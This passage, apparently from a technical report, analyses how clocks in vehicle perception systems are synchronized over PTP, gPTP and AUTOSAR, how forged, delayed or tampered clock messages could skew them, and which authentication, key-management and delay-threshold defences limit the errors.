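Cameras have the same problem on a smaller scale. Boxan and colleagues define an image's timestamp as the start of exposure. In the forum thread *How to get exposure start time (UNIX/Epoch) and exposure duration in DriveWorks*, a developer knew only when the frame's transfer started and asked whether subtracting the exposure duration would give the exposure start time. The exposure lasted 10 ms, so confusing its start with its end would cause an error of twice the limit. The specification should define the exact moment each sensor's timestamp refers to, and the test should measure the timestamp against that moment.

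### From the crystal to the operating system's clock

A clock in a vehicle computer relies on an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal that vibrates at a nearly constant frequency. A counter in the chip adds up the cycles from power-on. As Nasrullah and Anwar explain, the operating system converts this count into the time of day using the crystal's frequency and a reference time from the network. It updates its clock at regular interrupts and reads the counter to work out the time between them.

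The network card has its own hardware clock, which timestamps PTP messages as they arrive and leave. In the Linux setup described in *Breaking Precision Time* (Soomro and Anwar, 2025), a program called ptp4l sets the network card's clock from the grandmaster, and a second program, phc2sys, sets the operating system's clock from the network card's. A camera driver that reads the operating system's clock depends on both programs. Most computers also have a real-time clock that keeps the date while the power is off.

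| Clock | What it provides | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal oscillator | A steady signal | Temperature and other physical influences |
| Processor's counter | Time since power-up | Privileged software, on many chips |
| Network card's hardware clock | Times of PTP messages | The PTP program and any software with kernel privileges |
| Real-time clock | Date and time of day | The operating system |
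| Operating system's clock | Timestamps for data that arrives without one | Synchronization programs and any software with kernel privileges |

A program with kernel privileges has the same powers as the core of the operating system. It can alter everything in this table except the crystal, although the term "hardware clock" can suggest otherwise. Current Intel and Arm processors protect the counter itself from being overwritten, but privileged software can write to an offset register, which lets one computer show different times to several virtual machines. On RISC-V processors, ordinary programs get a read-only copy of the counter. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) points out that any firmware at the highest privilege level can set the original.

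An attacker can also use power management to make the clock run fast or slow. When a processor changes its frequency to save power, a counter tied to that frequency changes rate too, so the clock drifts if the attacker changes the frequency without informing the operating system. Many modern chips have a fixed-frequency counter that avoids this, and engineers can require one when buying chips.

One vehicle computer can contain several of these chains. NVIDIA's *Time Synchronization (P2379)* explains that the older DRIVE PX 2 had multiple time domains because its components used different crystals and oscillators, so software had to convert timestamps between domains. Newer hardware still needs checking. In the thread *NVPPS PTP synchronization*, a developer working on camera triggering had a valid PTP connection and plausible readings from both the chip's counter and the PTP clock, but the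 most important part of the synchronization didn't seem to work as documented.

### Drift and holdover

Engineers state an oscillator's frequency error in parts per million (ppm). A clock that is 1 ppm fast gains 1 µs every second, and the accumulated error is the frequency error multiplied by the time since the last correction. Ordinary crystals are typically accurate to within about 20 ppm, and temperature-compensated oscillators are typically accurate to within about 1 ppm.

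| Frequency error | Time until 1 ms off | Time until 5 ms off | Error after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ppm | 50 s | 4 min 10 s | 72 ms |
| 10 ppm | 1 min 40 s | 8 min 20 s | 36 ms |
| 1 ppm | 16 min 40 s | 1 h 23 min | 3.6 ms |

These are the errors of a single clock. If the camera's clock runs 20 ppm fast and the LiDAR's runs 20 ppm slow, they drift 5 ms apart in just over two minutes.

LiDAR specifications fall into the same range. Ouster specifies a drift of 10 ppm and a total error below 20 ppm for its internal clock. Hesai specifies a drift of at most 1 µs per second (1 ppm) after the LiDAR loses its PTP source, but that figure assumes a constant temperature, and the sensor has to work from −40 to 85 °C. The drift may also be this low because the clock keeps the frequency correction it obtained from PTP, in which case a LiDAR that never had a PTP connection would drift more. An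 engineer who relies on an hour of holdover should test it while the sensor warms up from a cold start.

Nasrullah and Anwar give a higher estimate for cheap crystals, a loss of several minutes per day, which would be well over 1,000 ppm. At 20 ppm the loss is 1.7 seconds per day, so their estimate doesn't fit these sensors, but it is a reason to ask for the oscillator's specification in any low-cost part.

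Drift matters in normal operation too. With eight Sync messages per second, a 20 ppm clock drifts by 2.5 µs between messages, which is too much for a network with a target of less than 1 µs. Devices therefore correct the clock's rate as well as its reading. The same calculation shows how long a vehicle can keep sufficiently accurate time after losing satellite time.

### Attacks from inside the computer

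Soomro and Anwar tested what happens when an attacker already has kernel privileges on a computer that follows PTP. They connected two BeagleBone Black boards, small computers whose network hardware can timestamp PTP messages, and had one follow the other's time. Malicious code on the follower falsified that board's timekeeping but did not alter the network messages.

An injected constant error of 3 µs made the follower settle about 3 µs away from the correct time. Its corrections fell to almost zero, as if it had synchronized successfully. When the error instead grew by 0.05 µs per second, the clock was 10 µs off after 200 seconds. The software kept making small corrections but couldn't catch up. Random errors of around 0.5 µs made the clock jitter and stopped it from settling.

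Errors this small would not affect fusion. In 10 µs an oncoming car gets about half a millimetre closer, and a clock drifting by 0.05 µs per second would take more than a day to reach the 5 ms limit. The experiment matters for monitoring because it shows that a clock can report successful synchronization and still be wrong. Authenticating the PTP messages would not have helped, because they were all genuine. Soomro and Anwar didn't test whether an error of several milliseconds would also go unnoticed.

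In their case study on vehicle perception, Nasrullah and Anwar argue from the way the clocks work that an attacker with this access can also keep several versions of the operating system's clock and show each sensor system a different one. They report no test on a vehicle. The attack would affect cameras and other sensors that depend on the computer for their timestamps. A LiDAR with its own clock would still timestamp its scans correctly, but the fusion computer would pair them with images that have the wrong timestamps.

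Compromised virtualization software could do the same to entire operating systems, since it controls the counter that each one reads. If the camera and LiDAR software run in separate virtual machines, they could get different times even though neither operating system has been compromised.

### Disturbing the crystal

Physical attacks need no software access. Nasrullah and Anwar cite an experiment in which a laser aimed at a crystal oscillator changed its frequency by an amount that depended on the laser's power. The experimenters wanted to extract cryptographic keys, but the same effect would make a clock run fast or slow. Such an attack leaves no digital trace, but it requires physical access to the device, which in a vehicle usually means opening a housing.

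Laser detectors inside a chip may miss this attack because the crystal is a separate component. Nasrullah and Anwar suggest adapting an existing circuit that uses a second oscillator to detect irregularities in the clock signal. Regular Sync messages should also correct much of a slow frequency change. The crystal is probably most vulnerable during holdover, when nothing corrects it.

Another physical attack lowers the processor's supply voltage to cause calculation errors. An error while the operating system is updating its clock can make the time wrong even though the crystal and counter are working properly. Some processors let privileged software change the voltage, so this attack doesn't always require physical access.

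### Should a trusted execution environment keep the time?

A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that protects its code and data from the operating system. Timekeeping can be moved there if the operating system can't be trusted with the clock, but how well this works depends on the environment's access to hardware. Arm's TrustZone has its own secure counter and timer. Intel's SGX protects individual programs in areas called enclaves, but these reach most of the hardware through the operating system, which can delay the response when an enclave requests the time.

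TimeSeal protects SGX's time function against these delays. T3E takes the time from a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on the same computer, and lets the enclave use each timestamp only a limited number of times. At the limit, the enclave stops until a new timestamp arrives, so an attacker can't make it run indefinitely on an old one. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) explains why the limit is hard to set. A limit that is too low stops the enclave when there is no attack, and one that is too high allows harmful delays. The right value depends on the program, its workload and the hardware. In a vehicle, an enclave that stops by mistake would leave sensor data without timestamps.

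Other designs use several clocks. *Aurora* (2018) gives enclaves the values of the real-time clock and other hardware timers, and assumes an attack if any of these values goes backwards. That rule would miss a clock that runs slowly but always forwards. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) uses a group of enclaves as clock servers. When one detects an interruption, it gets a new timestamp from another enclave or, if that fails, from an external time server. Triad was designed for cloud computers, and a car may not have enough independent machines to form such a group.

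Nasrullah and Anwar raise two objections to TimeSeal and T3E. First, any program that needs the trusted time has to run inside the protected environment, which adds to the code that the security of everything else there depends on. For a vehicle, this could mean moving in camera drivers and LiDAR software from several suppliers, and a flaw in any of them could endanger the cryptographic keys stored there. Second, neither system securely synchronizes its clock with those of other devices, which sensor fusion requires.

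Protected environments also have flaws. For 2018 to 2023, Nasrullah and Anwar count 50 known vulnerabilities in OP-TEE, a common open-source system for TrustZone, 7 of them critical. They count 1,198 in the Linux kernel, 549 of them critical. OP-TEE is smaller and has far fewer known vulnerabilities, although researchers may also have examined Linux more closely. A small timekeeping service in TrustZone is easier to defend than one that brings whole applications with it. Nasrullah and Anwar built a small service of this kind, Timeguard, in 2024.

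In the proposed alternative, all software could read a fixed-frequency counter, but none could change it. A separate processor would synchronize the time with the network and write the corrections to registers that are read-only for the main processor. Firmware would control how precisely programs can read the time, because very precise clocks help attackers spy on other programs. The proposal is still a set of recommendations, and it needs new hardware.

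Some vehicle computers already have a suitable separate processor. On NVIDIA's DRIVE platforms, the safety microcontroller can timestamp CAN messages and supply the network's time. This keeps part of the timekeeping outside the main operating system, but the main processor still has its own clock, which an attacker with kernel privileges can change.

Even a perfect trusted clock on the fusion computer can prove only when a message arrived, not when the sensor captured its contents. In the camera measurements, the difference was around 50 ms. The system therefore needs a hardware trigger or timestamping inside the sensor as well as a trusted clock.

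### What it costs, and the error it inherits

Hardware triggering needs little circuitry. PerceptIn's circuit used 6,900 lookup tables and 7,100 registers, the building blocks of a programmable chip. The company's first products synchronized in software with NTP, the internet's standard time protocol, and the time could differ by up to 20 ms between sensors. PTP reduced this to about 100 µs.

Hardware triggering takes more effort to integrate. Boxan and colleagues had to do without it because it needed extra wiring and some of their sensors didn't support it. One sensor's rate also has to be a multiple of the other's. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) found few published designs with enough detail to reuse. Its open-source circuit connects a LiDAR to three cameras, with an adjustable delay for each camera, and an extended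 version for vehicles supports seven.

A hardware clock keeps slow drivers and busy processors from affecting timestamps, but it is only as accurate as the time it receives. Hesai's 1 µs and Ouster's offset of −14 are measured against the grandmaster, so an error in the grandmaster would not appear in either figure. In PTP mode, an Ouster sensor's clock never runs backwards. It jumps forward if the network's time is ahead and slows down if the network's time is behind. A false grandmaster could therefore push the clock ahead in one step, and recovery could take much longer.

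The sensor can also use its internal oscillator instead of the network's time. False PTP messages then cannot affect it, but its clock counts from the moment it was switched on and can drift by up to 72 ms per hour. Most vehicles need the network's time, so their sensors must be able to distinguish genuine clock messages from forged ones.

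## Authenticating the messages that set the clocks

The simplest protection against a false clock is to fix which device is the grandmaster, so that another device can't take over the role through an election. Fotouhi, Buscemi and colleagues demonstrated such a takeover in *Assessing the Impact of Attacks on an Automotive Ethernet Time Synchronization Testbed* (2023), using two small gPTP networks, one with three commercial switches and one in which a Linux computer did the switching. The false grandmaster kept the other clocks at the wrong time for as long as the attack lasted. However, fixing the role leaves the network without a replacement if the grandmaster fails.

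Fixing the role doesn't prove who sent a message. A gPTP switch should accept Sync messages only on the port that leads to the grandmaster and drop them on every other port. In both test networks, the switches failed to recognise some forged messages as gPTP and forwarded them as ordinary traffic, and the receiving devices acted on them. The attacker needed only network access. The real grandmaster kept sending, so the clocks jumped between the false time and the true one. The attack could shift all the clocks together or only one, and shifting one is enough to break the pairing of camera and LiDAR data.

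Fotouhi and colleagues recommend that switches and receivers check every message's protocol type first. Two separate implementations had the same fault, so an engineer should test the vehicle's own switches for it rather than rely on a data sheet that lists gPTP support.

AUTOSAR's R25-11 release of November 2025 offers another simple check, an optional setting that makes a device discard Sync messages from a second source and report an error. This catches misconfigured devices and careless attackers, but not forged messages that carry the real grandmaster's identity. The release also includes a draft of a dynamic port role, in which a port follows the sender as soon as it receives a Sync message. This gives up the advantage of fixed roles, so a secure configuration should assign every port's role explicitly.

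### The authentication field in IEEE 1588-2019

The 2008 edition of PTP had only an experimental security annex, which several researchers criticised for its high overhead. The 2019 edition replaced it with an optional authentication field that a device appends to its messages. *Next Steps in Security for Time Synchronization* (Shereen, Bitard and colleagues, 2019) describes an early implementation built from the draft standard.

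The field contains an authentication tag and a pointer to the security settings that apply. The receiver keeps these settings in two tables, one listing which messages need protection and the other holding the keys and algorithms. An earlier draft put a flag in the message header to mark the message as secured. The IEEE dropped the flag because it added no security and an attacker could have exploited a false one. A receiver should decide from its own policy whether a message needs a tag.

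The standard offers two ways to check the tag. In one, immediate checking, the receiver verifies the tag before using the message. A switch that changes the message, for instance to update the correction value, has to compute a new tag, so it needs the key. Since gPTP sends the same time to many devices, they usually share one group key.

With delayed checking, the grandmaster computes a message's tag with a key that no other device has yet and reveals the key in a later message. Receivers store the first message and check it when the key arrives. By then, they no longer accept new messages made with that key, so it can't be used for forgery. The usual scheme, TESLA, takes its keys from a chain in which hashing each newly revealed key gives the previous one. A receiver that holds the start of the chain can therefore confirm that a key came from the grandmaster. The receiver also needs a roughly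 correct clock to confirm that the message arrived before the key became public.

A receiver can wait for the key before it corrects its clock, or correct the clock at once and undo the change if the check fails. Undoing a correction is awkward in a vehicle because the sensor may already have stamped data with the false time. According to Fotouhi, Buscemi and colleagues, in *Evaluation of PTP Security Controls on gPTP* (2023), this option is insufficient on its own under the IEEE standard.

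### Why delayed checking suits gPTP badly

The grandmaster's tag can protect only the fields that don't change on the way to the receiver. In general PTP, a switch can forward a message and change little more than the correction value. The tag calculation treats changeable fields as zero, so it doesn't protect them. In gPTP, every switch takes part in the protocol and rewrites much more, including the sender's clock identity, the sequence number and several appended fields. Delayed checking still protects the grandmaster's original timestamp, but not these fields.

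The receiver adds the correction value to the timestamp, so the correction matters just as much. It is normally a few microseconds, but AUTOSAR's *Time Synchronization Protocol Specification* (2024) allows values up to 281,474,976,710,655 ns, or about 78 hours. An attacker who controls a switch could therefore falsify the time without changing the part that delayed checking protects.

Fotouhi and colleagues tested both kinds of protection on three small computers that served as grandmaster, switch and receiver. One tag covered the whole message and used a group key. A second, end-to-end tag covered only the fields the switch left unchanged. The key for this second tag was in place from the start, so the experiment did not test releasing keys later. The team protected only Announce and Follow_Up messages because linuxptp, the open-source package that includes ptp4l, accepted appended fields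 on only some message types.

The group tag stopped attackers who had no key. The end-to-end tag also stopped an attacker with the group key from changing the original timestamp, but that attacker could still exploit the fields that switches rewrite, make the switch reject the real grandmaster's messages, and set the receiver's clock back.

### AUTOSAR's secured time synchronization

AUTOSAR's own method, which it introduced in 2022, checks each message immediately and accepts that switches will change it. It works as follows:

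1. After sending a Sync message, the grandmaster assembles the Follow_Up, whose correction value usually starts at zero.
2. It adds a freshness value, computes a tag over the message and appends the tag.
3. Each switch on the way checks the tag, updates the correction value and computes a new tag. If the check fails, the switch discards the message.
4. The receiver checks the freshness value and the tag. If both are valid, it uses the time. Otherwise it discards the Follow_Up, waits for the next Sync and reports a security event to the vehicle's intrusion detection system.

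Shah and Kumaraswamy (2022), in *Secure Global Time Synchronization*, explain the choice made in the third step. Their company, Elektrobit, was responsible for the concept. Each switch could have kept the existing tag and added a second one for the new correction value, but they chose to replace the tag because that is less complex. As a result, the receiver's tag comes from the last switch, not from the grandmaster, so the receiver has to trust every switch in between.

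If the carmaker chooses digital signatures instead of shared-key tags, a Follow_Up message can carry a signature of up to 1,061 bytes, split across five fields, which is ample for the common methods. Each switch still has to replace the grandmaster's signature with its own when it changes the message.

The freshness value only increases and can be up to 64 bits long. The sender may transmit only part of it but uses the full value to compute the tag. AUTOSAR makes the freshness value optional, but leaving it out is risky. The message's ordinary sequence number has only 16 bits, so at eight messages per second it repeats after 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the key hasn't changed by then, an old message can have both a valid tag and an acceptable sequence number. After start-up, a receiver also accepts the first Sync message whatever its sequence number.

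How much protection the tag gives depends on one setting in the receiver:

| Receiver's setting | Follow_Up with a tag | Follow_Up without a tag |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Checks the tag | Rejects the message |
| Optional | Checks the tag | Accepts the message |
| Ignored | Accepts without checking | Accepts the message |
| Not verified | Rejects the message | Accepts the message |

Only the first setting stops an attacker who has no key, because the others let the attacker leave out the tag. The "optional" setting may be useful while a carmaker introduces the method, but a finished vehicle should not use it. Carmakers can also add their own fields to the message, and the tag doesn't cover any that come after it.

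Sometimes the grandmaster can't produce a tag, for example because its cryptographic unit takes too long. It then sets a flag in the Follow_Up message, and receivers that require a tag reject the message. So an overloaded cryptographic unit can have the same effect as an attack. AUTOSAR's R25-11 release includes draft rules for retrying when the unit is busy, up to a configured number of attempts.

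A single rejected message does little harm, since even a 20 ppm clock takes more than four minutes to drift by 5 ms. But if every message fails authentication for several minutes, the vehicle is in holdover and has to respond accordingly.

### What AUTOSAR's tag doesn't cover

The tag protects the Follow_Up message but not the Sync message before it, whose arrival determines which local time the receiver compares with the grandmaster's. If a second Sync arrives while the receiver is waiting for a Follow_Up, the receiver discards the Sync and starts again. It can also discard clock messages that arrive too soon after one another. AUTOSAR introduced these rules partly to counter forged Sync messages but acknowledges that they don't detect every case. Each restart also loses a genuine correction.

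The messages that measure link delays have no tag either. In this measurement, a device sends a request at time t₁ and its neighbour receives it at t₂. The neighbour answers at t₃, and the answer arrives at t₄. If both clocks run at the same rate, the delay of the link is:

delay = ((t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂)) / 2

If the exchange takes 101 µs and the neighbour held the request for 100 µs, the one-way delay is half the difference, or 0.5 µs. A forged answer that gives the holding time as 90 µs would raise the calculated delay to 5.5 µs and make the clock wrong by 5 µs. That is more than a precise network should tolerate but only a thousandth of the 5 ms limit for perception. To cause an error of 5 ms, a forged answer would have to make a cable of a few metres appear about 1,000 km long.

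A plausibility check can catch an error of that size. AUTOSAR devices discard any measured delay above a configured threshold and keep the previous value. They can also use a fixed delay instead of measuring it, since the cables in a car don't change. Shah and Kumaraswamy consider a fixed value sufficient for most uses, but see a need for measurement in audio and video networks after a repair that replaces parts or wiring. For sensor fusion, a fixed delay is simpler and removes the unprotected messages from the calculation.

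As of 2022, AUTOSAR's method worked on CAN FD, whose messages hold up to 64 bytes, but not on the older classic CAN, whose messages hold only 8. Shah and Kumaraswamy judged that any solution for classic CAN would leave vulnerabilities because the tag and freshness value don't fit. A radar on a classic CAN network therefore shouldn't depend on that network for its time. Instead, the receiving computer can timestamp the radar's messages at its CAN controller, using a clock set over authenticated Ethernet.

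Mixed equipment can also remove the protection. A switch that doesn't support AUTOSAR's extension isn't supposed to pass it on, so the tag would be lost. A setting for strict compatibility with IEEE 802.1AS leaves the extension out. NVIDIA says that on an older version of its DRIVE platform, the microcontroller that supplies the time uses AUTOSAR's modules, while the main processor uses an adapted version of linuxptp. In such a design, the engineer has to confirm that both ends can handle the tag.

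Two field names in the specification are easy to confuse. "Time Authenticated" contains the cryptographic tag, while "Time Secured" contains an older kind of protection, an 8-bit checksum (CRC). A CRC detects accidental errors such as flipped bits, but it uses no secret key, so an attacker who changes the time can compute a matching CRC. AUTOSAR states that "CRC secured" does not imply a cybersecurity solution, but a supplier that calls its time messages "secured" may still mean only that they carry a CRC.

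### MACsec: protecting every link

MACsec, defined in IEEE 802.1AE, protects all Ethernet traffic between two neighbouring devices, including the Sync and path-delay messages that AUTOSAR leaves without a tag. The sender adds a packet number and a tag to each frame and can also encrypt its contents. The receiver checks the frame and removes the protection before passing the frame on.

The packet number increases with each frame. The receiver rejects a frame if its number is too far below the highest one received, and the permitted distance is called the replay window. With a window of zero, frames must arrive in order, and the receiver rejects every repeated frame. With a larger window, it accepts some frames that arrive out of order, but also copies of recent frames. On a direct link in a vehicle, the window can usually be zero unless the equipment reorders frames by priority.

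MACsec can make timestamps less accurate. A device should record when a clock message passes a fixed point close to the cable. If it encrypts the message after that point, the timestamp leaves out the encryption time, and decryption causes the same problem at the receiver. Engineers could correct for a constant delay, but the encryption and decryption delays can vary from message to message. If the device encrypts the message before timestamping it, it can no longer write the departure time into that message. gPTP avoids this by sending the time separately in a Follow_Up message.

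Fotouhi and colleagues therefore write that MACsec is suitable for PTP only with this two-message method and a limit on the variation in delay. This variation was one reason they chose the authentication field for their own tests. It matters less for perception than for functions that need sub-microsecond accuracy. A full-size frame takes about 12 µs to send at 1 Gbit/s, so a clock message that had to wait for one would be late by about a four-hundredth of the 5 ms limit.

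When Shah and Kumaraswamy reviewed the options in 2022, MACsec was still being standardised for cars, and researchers were investigating whether suitable switches could meet automotive requirements such as a short start-up and rapid first synchronisation. A vehicle needs correct time soon after it is switched on, but its devices must first agree on keys. IPsec, another common form of network encryption, can't be used instead because it protects IP traffic, and gPTP runs directly on Ethernet.

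MACsec proves only that a frame came from the neighbouring device. If a compromised LiDAR sends a forged clock message and the switch wrongly handles it as ordinary traffic, the switch forwards the message with valid MACsec protection on the next link. Switches therefore still have to filter gPTP messages correctly, and the switches in the 2023 attack tests did not.

### What authentication costs

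Shereen and colleagues measured how authentication affects clock synchronization, using three servers as master, switch and receiver, each with a network card that timestamps messages in hardware. They compared no security, immediate checking of all messages, and a mixture of immediate and delayed checking. They recorded the receiver's clock corrections for ten 30-minute intervals in each case, alternating between cases so that natural changes in the clocks would affect all three equally.

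Immediate checking delayed Sync messages in the switch by an extra 70 µs on average, and the mixture delayed them by an extra 10 µs. Neither detectably changed the clock corrections. The correction value includes the extra time, so the receiver can allow for it. Fotouhi and colleagues attribute the larger delay to the mixture in their summary of this experiment, but the original measurements show that immediate checking caused it.

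Small errors that a single switch would not reveal could add up in larger networks, so Rezabek, Helm and colleagues tested immediate checking in chains of four to nine hops in *PTP Security Measures and their Impact on Synchronization Accuracy* (2022). They used ordinary hardware, added the authentication field to linuxptp and tested three hash algorithms of different speeds, as well as artificial delays of 100 µs to represent slower algorithms. The security extensions had no significant effect on synchronization, but the measurements were precise only to within 40 ns, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

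Without security, the clock error in these chains had a standard deviation of between 90 and 571 ns, depending on the type of switch and how delays were measured. The table compares these figures with the 5 ms limit from the oncoming-car example.

| Quantity | Size | Share of the 5 ms limit | Change in distance, both cars at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time in the switch, immediate checking | 70 µs | 1.4% | 3.9 mm |
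| Extra time in the switch, mixed checking | 10 µs | 0.2% | 0.6 mm |
| Largest standard deviation without security | 571 ns | 0.01% | 0.03 mm |
| Smallest effect the chain test could detect | 40 ns | 0.001% | 0.002 mm |

The values in the first two rows would become clock errors only if the switch failed to correct for the time it held the message. Even then, the clock would be precise enough for perception after the message had passed through several switches.

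Shereen and colleagues measured the receiver's computing time on one processor thread at 1.2 GHz. It was 8 ms per minute without security, 24 ms with immediate checking and 27 ms with the mixture. Security at least tripled the computing time, but the total was still less than 0.05% of the processor's time. A small microcontroller is slower and may receive more clock messages per second, so its supplier should repeat the measurement.

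The tag adds little traffic. In AUTOSAR's format, a 64-bit freshness value and a 16-byte tag add 39 bytes to a 76-byte Follow_Up message. At eight messages per second, that is about 2.5 kbit/s, a negligible share of a 100 Mbit/s link.

This evidence comes from general PTP on servers and ordinary network hardware. Fotouhi and colleagues chose the authentication field for gPTP partly because of its low overhead, but they measured how well it stopped attacks and did not measure the overhead. A carmaker still has to test the actual switches and microcontrollers, especially at start-up, when many devices need keys and time at once. Based on the published figures, though, loss of accuracy is not a good reason to leave a perception system's clock messages unauthenticated.

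### Keys, and what one compromised device can do

The authentication field works only if the right devices have the right keys, but IEEE 1588-2019 does not require a particular way of distributing them. Shereen and colleagues explain that the standard outlines two automated schemes, GDOI for group keys and TESLA for delayed checking, but also permits manual distribution. In all three experimental implementations, the researchers set the keys in advance.

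Many manufacturers install the keys during production. This suits cars because their devices rarely change, and it avoids a key exchange at every start. But a workshop that replaces a LiDAR or a switch needs a secure way to give the new part its key. Keys should differ between vehicles, because otherwise an attacker who extracts one from a scrapped car could use it against the whole fleet.

Factory keys also tend to stay in use for a long time. Rezabek and colleagues list fresh keys among the requirements for protection against replay, and changing keys while the system is running requires automated key management. With AUTOSAR's method, a long freshness value never repeats in practice, which makes frequent key changes less urgent, but it doesn't help if someone has stolen the key.

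The greatest weakness of a group key is that any device that holds it can impersonate the grandmaster, so an attacker who compromises one LiDAR can give every other device a false time. In the gPTP tests by Fotouhi and colleagues, a device with valid keys could still win the election for grandmaster, and the effect was the same as with no security. A fixed grandmaster prevents that election, but a device with the group key can still forge other messages.

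Fotouhi and colleagues propose a separate key for each pair of neighbouring devices to protect the whole message. This suits gPTP because each switch rewrites the message anyway. A compromised LiDAR would have only the key for its own link, and the switch at the other end need not accept time from it. They have not tested the proposal on their testbed, and they expect key management to be its main drawback. In a network without loops, the number of links is one less than the number of devices, so a grandmaster, two switches and nine sensors would need 11 keys instead of one.

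The choice of keys determines which compromised devices can give another sensor a false time, provided that the switches drop clock messages from the wrong ports:

| Protection | Devices that could falsify another sensor's time |
|---|---|
| One group key | Any device that holds the key |
| Group key and an end-to-end tag from the grandmaster | Any device that holds the group key, through the fields that switches rewrite |
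| A separate key for each link | The grandmaster and the switches between it and the sensor |
| A signature that each switch replaces with its own | The grandmaster and the switches between it and the sensor |

Signatures give the same protection as separate link keys, and signing makes keys easier to distribute because a sensor needs only its neighbour's public key. However, each switch has to compute a signature for every Follow_Up message.

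A group key is therefore not enough if the vehicle must withstand a compromised sensor. Separate link keys or signatures protect the clock messages in that case, provided that roles are fixed and the switches filter correctly. The vehicle still has to trust the grandmaster and the switches, so they need the strongest protection against compromise. Whatever keys are used, authentication cannot detect that someone has delayed a genuine message, because its tag is still valid when it arrives.

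## Limiting delay attacks, which authentication does not stop

In a delay attack, an attacker holds back a genuine clock message and then passes it on unchanged. Its authentication tag is still valid, and so is its freshness value, because no newer message has arrived before it. The receiver accepts the message and sets its clock wrong.

Nasrullah and Anwar point out that delaying a message that gives the current time makes its content false. A delay does less harm to other data, such as a temperature reading, which is out of date when it arrives late but still correct for the moment the sensor took it. AUTOSAR allows the freshness value to be a time instead of a counter, but a receiver can only tell that this time is old if its own clock is already about right.

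Encryption doesn't stop delay attacks either. Annessi, Fabini and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker can learn enough from statistical analysis of encrypted PTP traffic to delay selected messages, whether the network uses IPsec, MACsec or TLS. According to *Towards an increased detection sensitivity of time delay attacks*, none of the security mechanisms in IEEE 1588-2019 fully protects against delay.

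The attacker must add the delay either on a cable between two devices, which in a car usually means fitting hardware into the wiring, or in a switch that misreports its holding time. Queues in switches that report their holding time correctly are already covered by the correction value. A delay on the cable to one LiDAR shifts only that LiDAR's clock and can spoil its pairing with the camera, while a delay next to the grandmaster shifts every clock further down the line by the same amount.

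### How a delay becomes a clock error

gPTP devices calculate a link's delay from the times at which a request and its answer leave and arrive:

link delay = ((t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂)) / 2

Halving assumes that the request and the answer took equally long on the cable. The device can't check this from the four times, because t₁ and t₄ come from its own clock and t₂ and t₃ from the neighbour's. The clocks may differ by an unknown amount, so t₂ − t₁ doesn't give the one-way delay.

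Suppose a message takes 0.5 µs each way and an attacker adds 2 µs to the answer. The two messages then spend 3 µs on the link, and the device calculates a delay of 1.5 µs instead of 0.5 µs. When the next Sync message arrives on time, the device adds 1 µs too much, so its clock runs ahead by half the added delay.

The same rule applies when general PTP measures the delay over the whole path between master and receiver instead of over each link. In *PTPsec*, Finkenzeller, Butowski and colleagues (2024) call the difference between the delays in the two directions the asymmetry, α, and show that it causes a clock error of α/2.

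In gPTP, the error also depends on which messages are late and on whether the device measures the link delay or uses a fixed value. For the same link and the same 2 µs, the formula gives these results:

| Messages that arrive 2 µs late | Measured link delay | Clock error if the device measures | Clock error with a fixed delay of 0.5 µs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answers in the delay measurement | 1.5 µs | 1 µs ahead | None |
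| Only the Sync messages | 0.5 µs | 2 µs behind | 2 µs behind |
| All messages towards the sensor | 1.5 µs | 1 µs behind | 2 µs behind |
| All messages in both directions | 2.5 µs | None | 2 µs behind |

A fixed value protects the clock from interference with the measurement, but the device no longer compensates for any part of a real delay.

None of these errors would affect perception, since the oncoming car from the earlier example gets only 0.06 mm closer in 1 µs. To reach the 5 ms limit, an attacker would have to delay Sync messages by 5 ms, or the answers in the delay measurement by 10 ms. Ethernovia, a maker of vehicle network chips, estimates in a contribution to the IEEE that data lines in a vehicle are shorter than 20 m and that signals take 5 ns per metre. The true delay is therefore below 100 ns, so the attacker would have to add at least 50,000 times as much.

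### Fixed and bounded delays

This gap makes AUTOSAR's threshold for measured link delays effective. A device discards any measurement above the threshold and keeps its previous value or, if it has none, uses one from its configuration. With a threshold of 1 µs, a false measurement can cause an error of at most 1 µs in each link's delay. The total over four links is at most 4 µs, less than a thousandth of the 5 ms limit.

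Finkenzeller and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold has to be generous to avoid false alarms, while one that adapts to recent measurements will follow a slowly growing delay. A generous threshold is less of a problem in a car, where the engineer knows the length of every cable and perception tolerates errors far above any sensible threshold. The risk of following a slowly growing delay is a good reason to keep the threshold fixed.

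Standard gPTP equipment may react differently to an excessive delay. On Extreme Networks switches, the port then no longer counts as capable of gPTP, according to *GPTP.asCapable.PdlayExcdIntTmr*, the reference page for the log message. This keeps the false delay value out, but it lets an attacker cut a sensor off from network time by delaying a few messages. AUTOSAR's rule keeps the clock running on the old value, which is better for a network whose cables don't change.

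Neither reaction necessarily raises an alarm. Extreme Networks classes its message as debugging information that requires no action. The security events that Shah and Kumaraswamy listed for AUTOSAR receivers in 2022 cover failed tags, missing freshness values and Sync and Follow_Up messages in the wrong order, but not excessive link delays. An engineer should have the device report excessive delays too, because a cable's delay would not normally increase tenfold in a finished car.

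A fixed link delay avoids the delay measurement, but the assessor also needs to check whether the device is set to compare the rates of neighbouring clocks. In AUTOSAR's R25-11 release, this comparison can use the same unprotected messages as the delay measurement, so a device with a fixed link delay may still exchange them. A changing delay would distort the comparison.

### What the limit costs after a repair

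Shah and Kumaraswamy expect carmakers to set the fixed delay in production or during servicing. A workshop that replaces parts or changes the wiring then has to update it. Forgetting to do so barely affects perception. A cable that is 5 m longer adds 25 ns, and even an error of 100 ns would put the oncoming car's position off by less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

A tight threshold can do more harm than an outdated delay value. Ethernovia notes that the limited resolution of hardware timestamps can even make a measured delay negative, so readings on a short cable vary noticeably. If a replacement part also has slower network hardware, measurements could exceed a 100 ns threshold even without an attack. An AUTOSAR device would then keep using the old value, while a standard gPTP port could stop synchronizing. A threshold of around 1 µs avoids most of these failures and still protects sensor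 fusion.

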